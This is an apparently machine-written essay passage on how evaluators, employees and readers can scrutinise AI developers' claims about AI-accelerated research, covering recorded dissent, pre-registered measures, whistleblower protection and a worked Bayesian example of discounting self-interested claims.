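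But the dissents did not change the main judgement, and the public heard little about them. A version published that month said only that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It did not name the agencies or explain that they included the government's experts on enrichment. Recorded dissent also helps readers less if each agency dissents in whichever direction favors its budget, as the armed services did over Soviet missiles.

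After the Iraq failure, Congress required the intelligence agencies to have someone regularly produce alternative analyses. Teams that write these analyses need members who might agree with the original estimate, which Team B in 1976 did not have. They may also need people who sincerely hold the opposing view. In a 2001 experiment by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, groups found more solutions to a problem when one member sincerely disagreed than when one played devil's advocate.

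Evaluators could adopt both practices with little extra work. METR, whose staff disagreed about the Anthropic evidence, could publish each researcher's estimate of the speed-up with a short reason, and invite a sceptical economist to read the same files and write a dissent. The developer would have to give the economist access, and it might prefer not to if it wanted a high estimate.

### Agreeing measures in advance

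Someone who chooses a measure after seeing the results can choose the one that suits them. Medical researchers try to prevent this by registering a trial's main outcome before it begins. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large American trials of ways to treat or prevent heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did.

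Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods, not randomized groups, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Ordinary care also improved over those years, which made it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. But many of the later trials found benefits on other outcomes, which researchers could have presented as the main result under the old rules.

AI developers could agree in advance to report some of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose. For each one, the researchers ask how hard it would be to collect and how much a company would mind revealing it:

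| Measure | What it could show | How it could mislead | How sensitive it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | Whether AI could do the work | Tests are tidier than real research, and companies may omit weak results | Low |
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast training or use becomes more efficient | It does not show whether AI caused the gain | Low to moderate |
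| How researchers spend their time | Whether they now direct AI instead of doing the work | Company priorities may have changed | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers | Whether the company needs fewer people | Staff can become more valuable until AI replaces them fully | Moderate to high |
| AI's part in major decisions | How much control people have handed over | Staff may understate it to protect their reputations | High |

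They also suggest tracking computing costs as a share of research spending. A developer that spends $600 million on computing and $400 million on staff has a share of 60%. If its computing costs doubled to $1.2 billion and its staff costs stayed the same, the share would rise to 75%. That could mean that AI was replacing labour or that chips had become more expensive.

A company's motives can differ from one measure to the next. Chan and his colleagues point out that a finding that people working with AI greatly outperform AI alone could undermine the marketing of AI agents, while the opposite result could alarm the public about jobs or a loss of control. A developer could withhold either result, but would find that harder if it had promised to publish the comparison every six months, whatever it finds.

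For the most sensitive measures, Chan and his colleagues recommend confidential reports to governments, possibly with public totals for the whole industry. Totals protect trade secrets but could hide one company that is moving much faster than the rest.

Developers have begun to discuss common standards, though mainly for testing models. In *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, OpenAI says that outside assessments should disclose the system tested, its tools, the resources available and the checks on the results. METR says its staff contributed to AEF-1, a standard for evaluators' independence, access and transparency. Neither commits a developer to publishing a fixed set of figures about its research speed. Anthropic has set its threshold in advance at a doubled rate of progress, but the company still decides how to measure that rate.

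### Protecting employees who report concerns

Employees already have the information that an evaluator has to request. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and found that employees had revealed 17% of them. In healthcare, where the government gives people who report fraud a share of the money it recovers, employees revealed 41% of cases, compared with 14% in other industries.

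In 82% of the cases where the whistleblowing employee's name was known, the employee claimed to have been fired, pushed out or moved to different duties. Protection from retaliation therefore matters, but the healthcare figures suggest that rewards matter too. Rewards also give employees a motive to make accusations, so someone has to check the accusations.

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish certain employees, mainly those who assess and manage safety risks, for reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. An engineer who noticed that research had doubled in speed might not be covered, and fast research is not illegal. But the law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a safety employee could report a published assessment that contradicted the company's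 own data.

The law has not removed the fear of dismissal. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said they had shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, he thinks they could discourage other employees from speaking to assessors.

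All three criticised OpenAI's new arrangements for assessors. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that he had asked colleagues why outside auditors were still negotiating for small improvements in access after Altman had promised them employee-like access, and that "nobody had a good answer." People who have just lost their jobs may resent their former employer, but Balesni's claim about the pledge is easy to check against what Altman said.

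### How a reader can discount a claim

Readers can't appoint auditors, but they can decide how much to change their views when someone with a stake in the matter makes a claim. They should first work out whether the claim is about the share of work done by AI, staff productivity or the research speed-up. They can then use Bayes' rule to revise their probabilities.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's research speed has doubled. The odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.43. The developer, which is courting investors, now says that the speed has doubled. The reader thinks it would say this 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false:

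0.43 × (0.90 ÷ 0.60) = 0.64, which is a probability of 39%

Now suppose the developer makes the same claim where it seems to go against its interest, for instance in a letter telling a regulator that it must adopt expensive safeguards. The reader thinks it would write such a letter only 50% of the time if the claim were true, because it would be tempted to stay silent, but just 5% of the time if it were false:

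0.43 × (0.50 ÷ 0.05) = 4.3, which is a probability of 81%

The letter is much stronger evidence, even though a developer whose speed had doubled would be more likely to tell investors than to send it.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a statement is against the speaker's interest. Anthropic's warning that it might soon meet its own threshold could be expensive, but it could also impress investors and reduce the risk of a lawsuit. A reader who gave more weight to these benefits might think there was a 25% chance that Anthropic would issue the warning if it were false. The probability would then rise from the same 30% to only 46%.

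Calculating the answer with both figures and treating the result as a range, here from 46% to 81%, is therefore safer. Readers should also choose the percentages before they see the result. Readers who own AI shares or have spent years warning about AI have motives too, and could ask someone on the other side of the debate to choose a second set of percentages.
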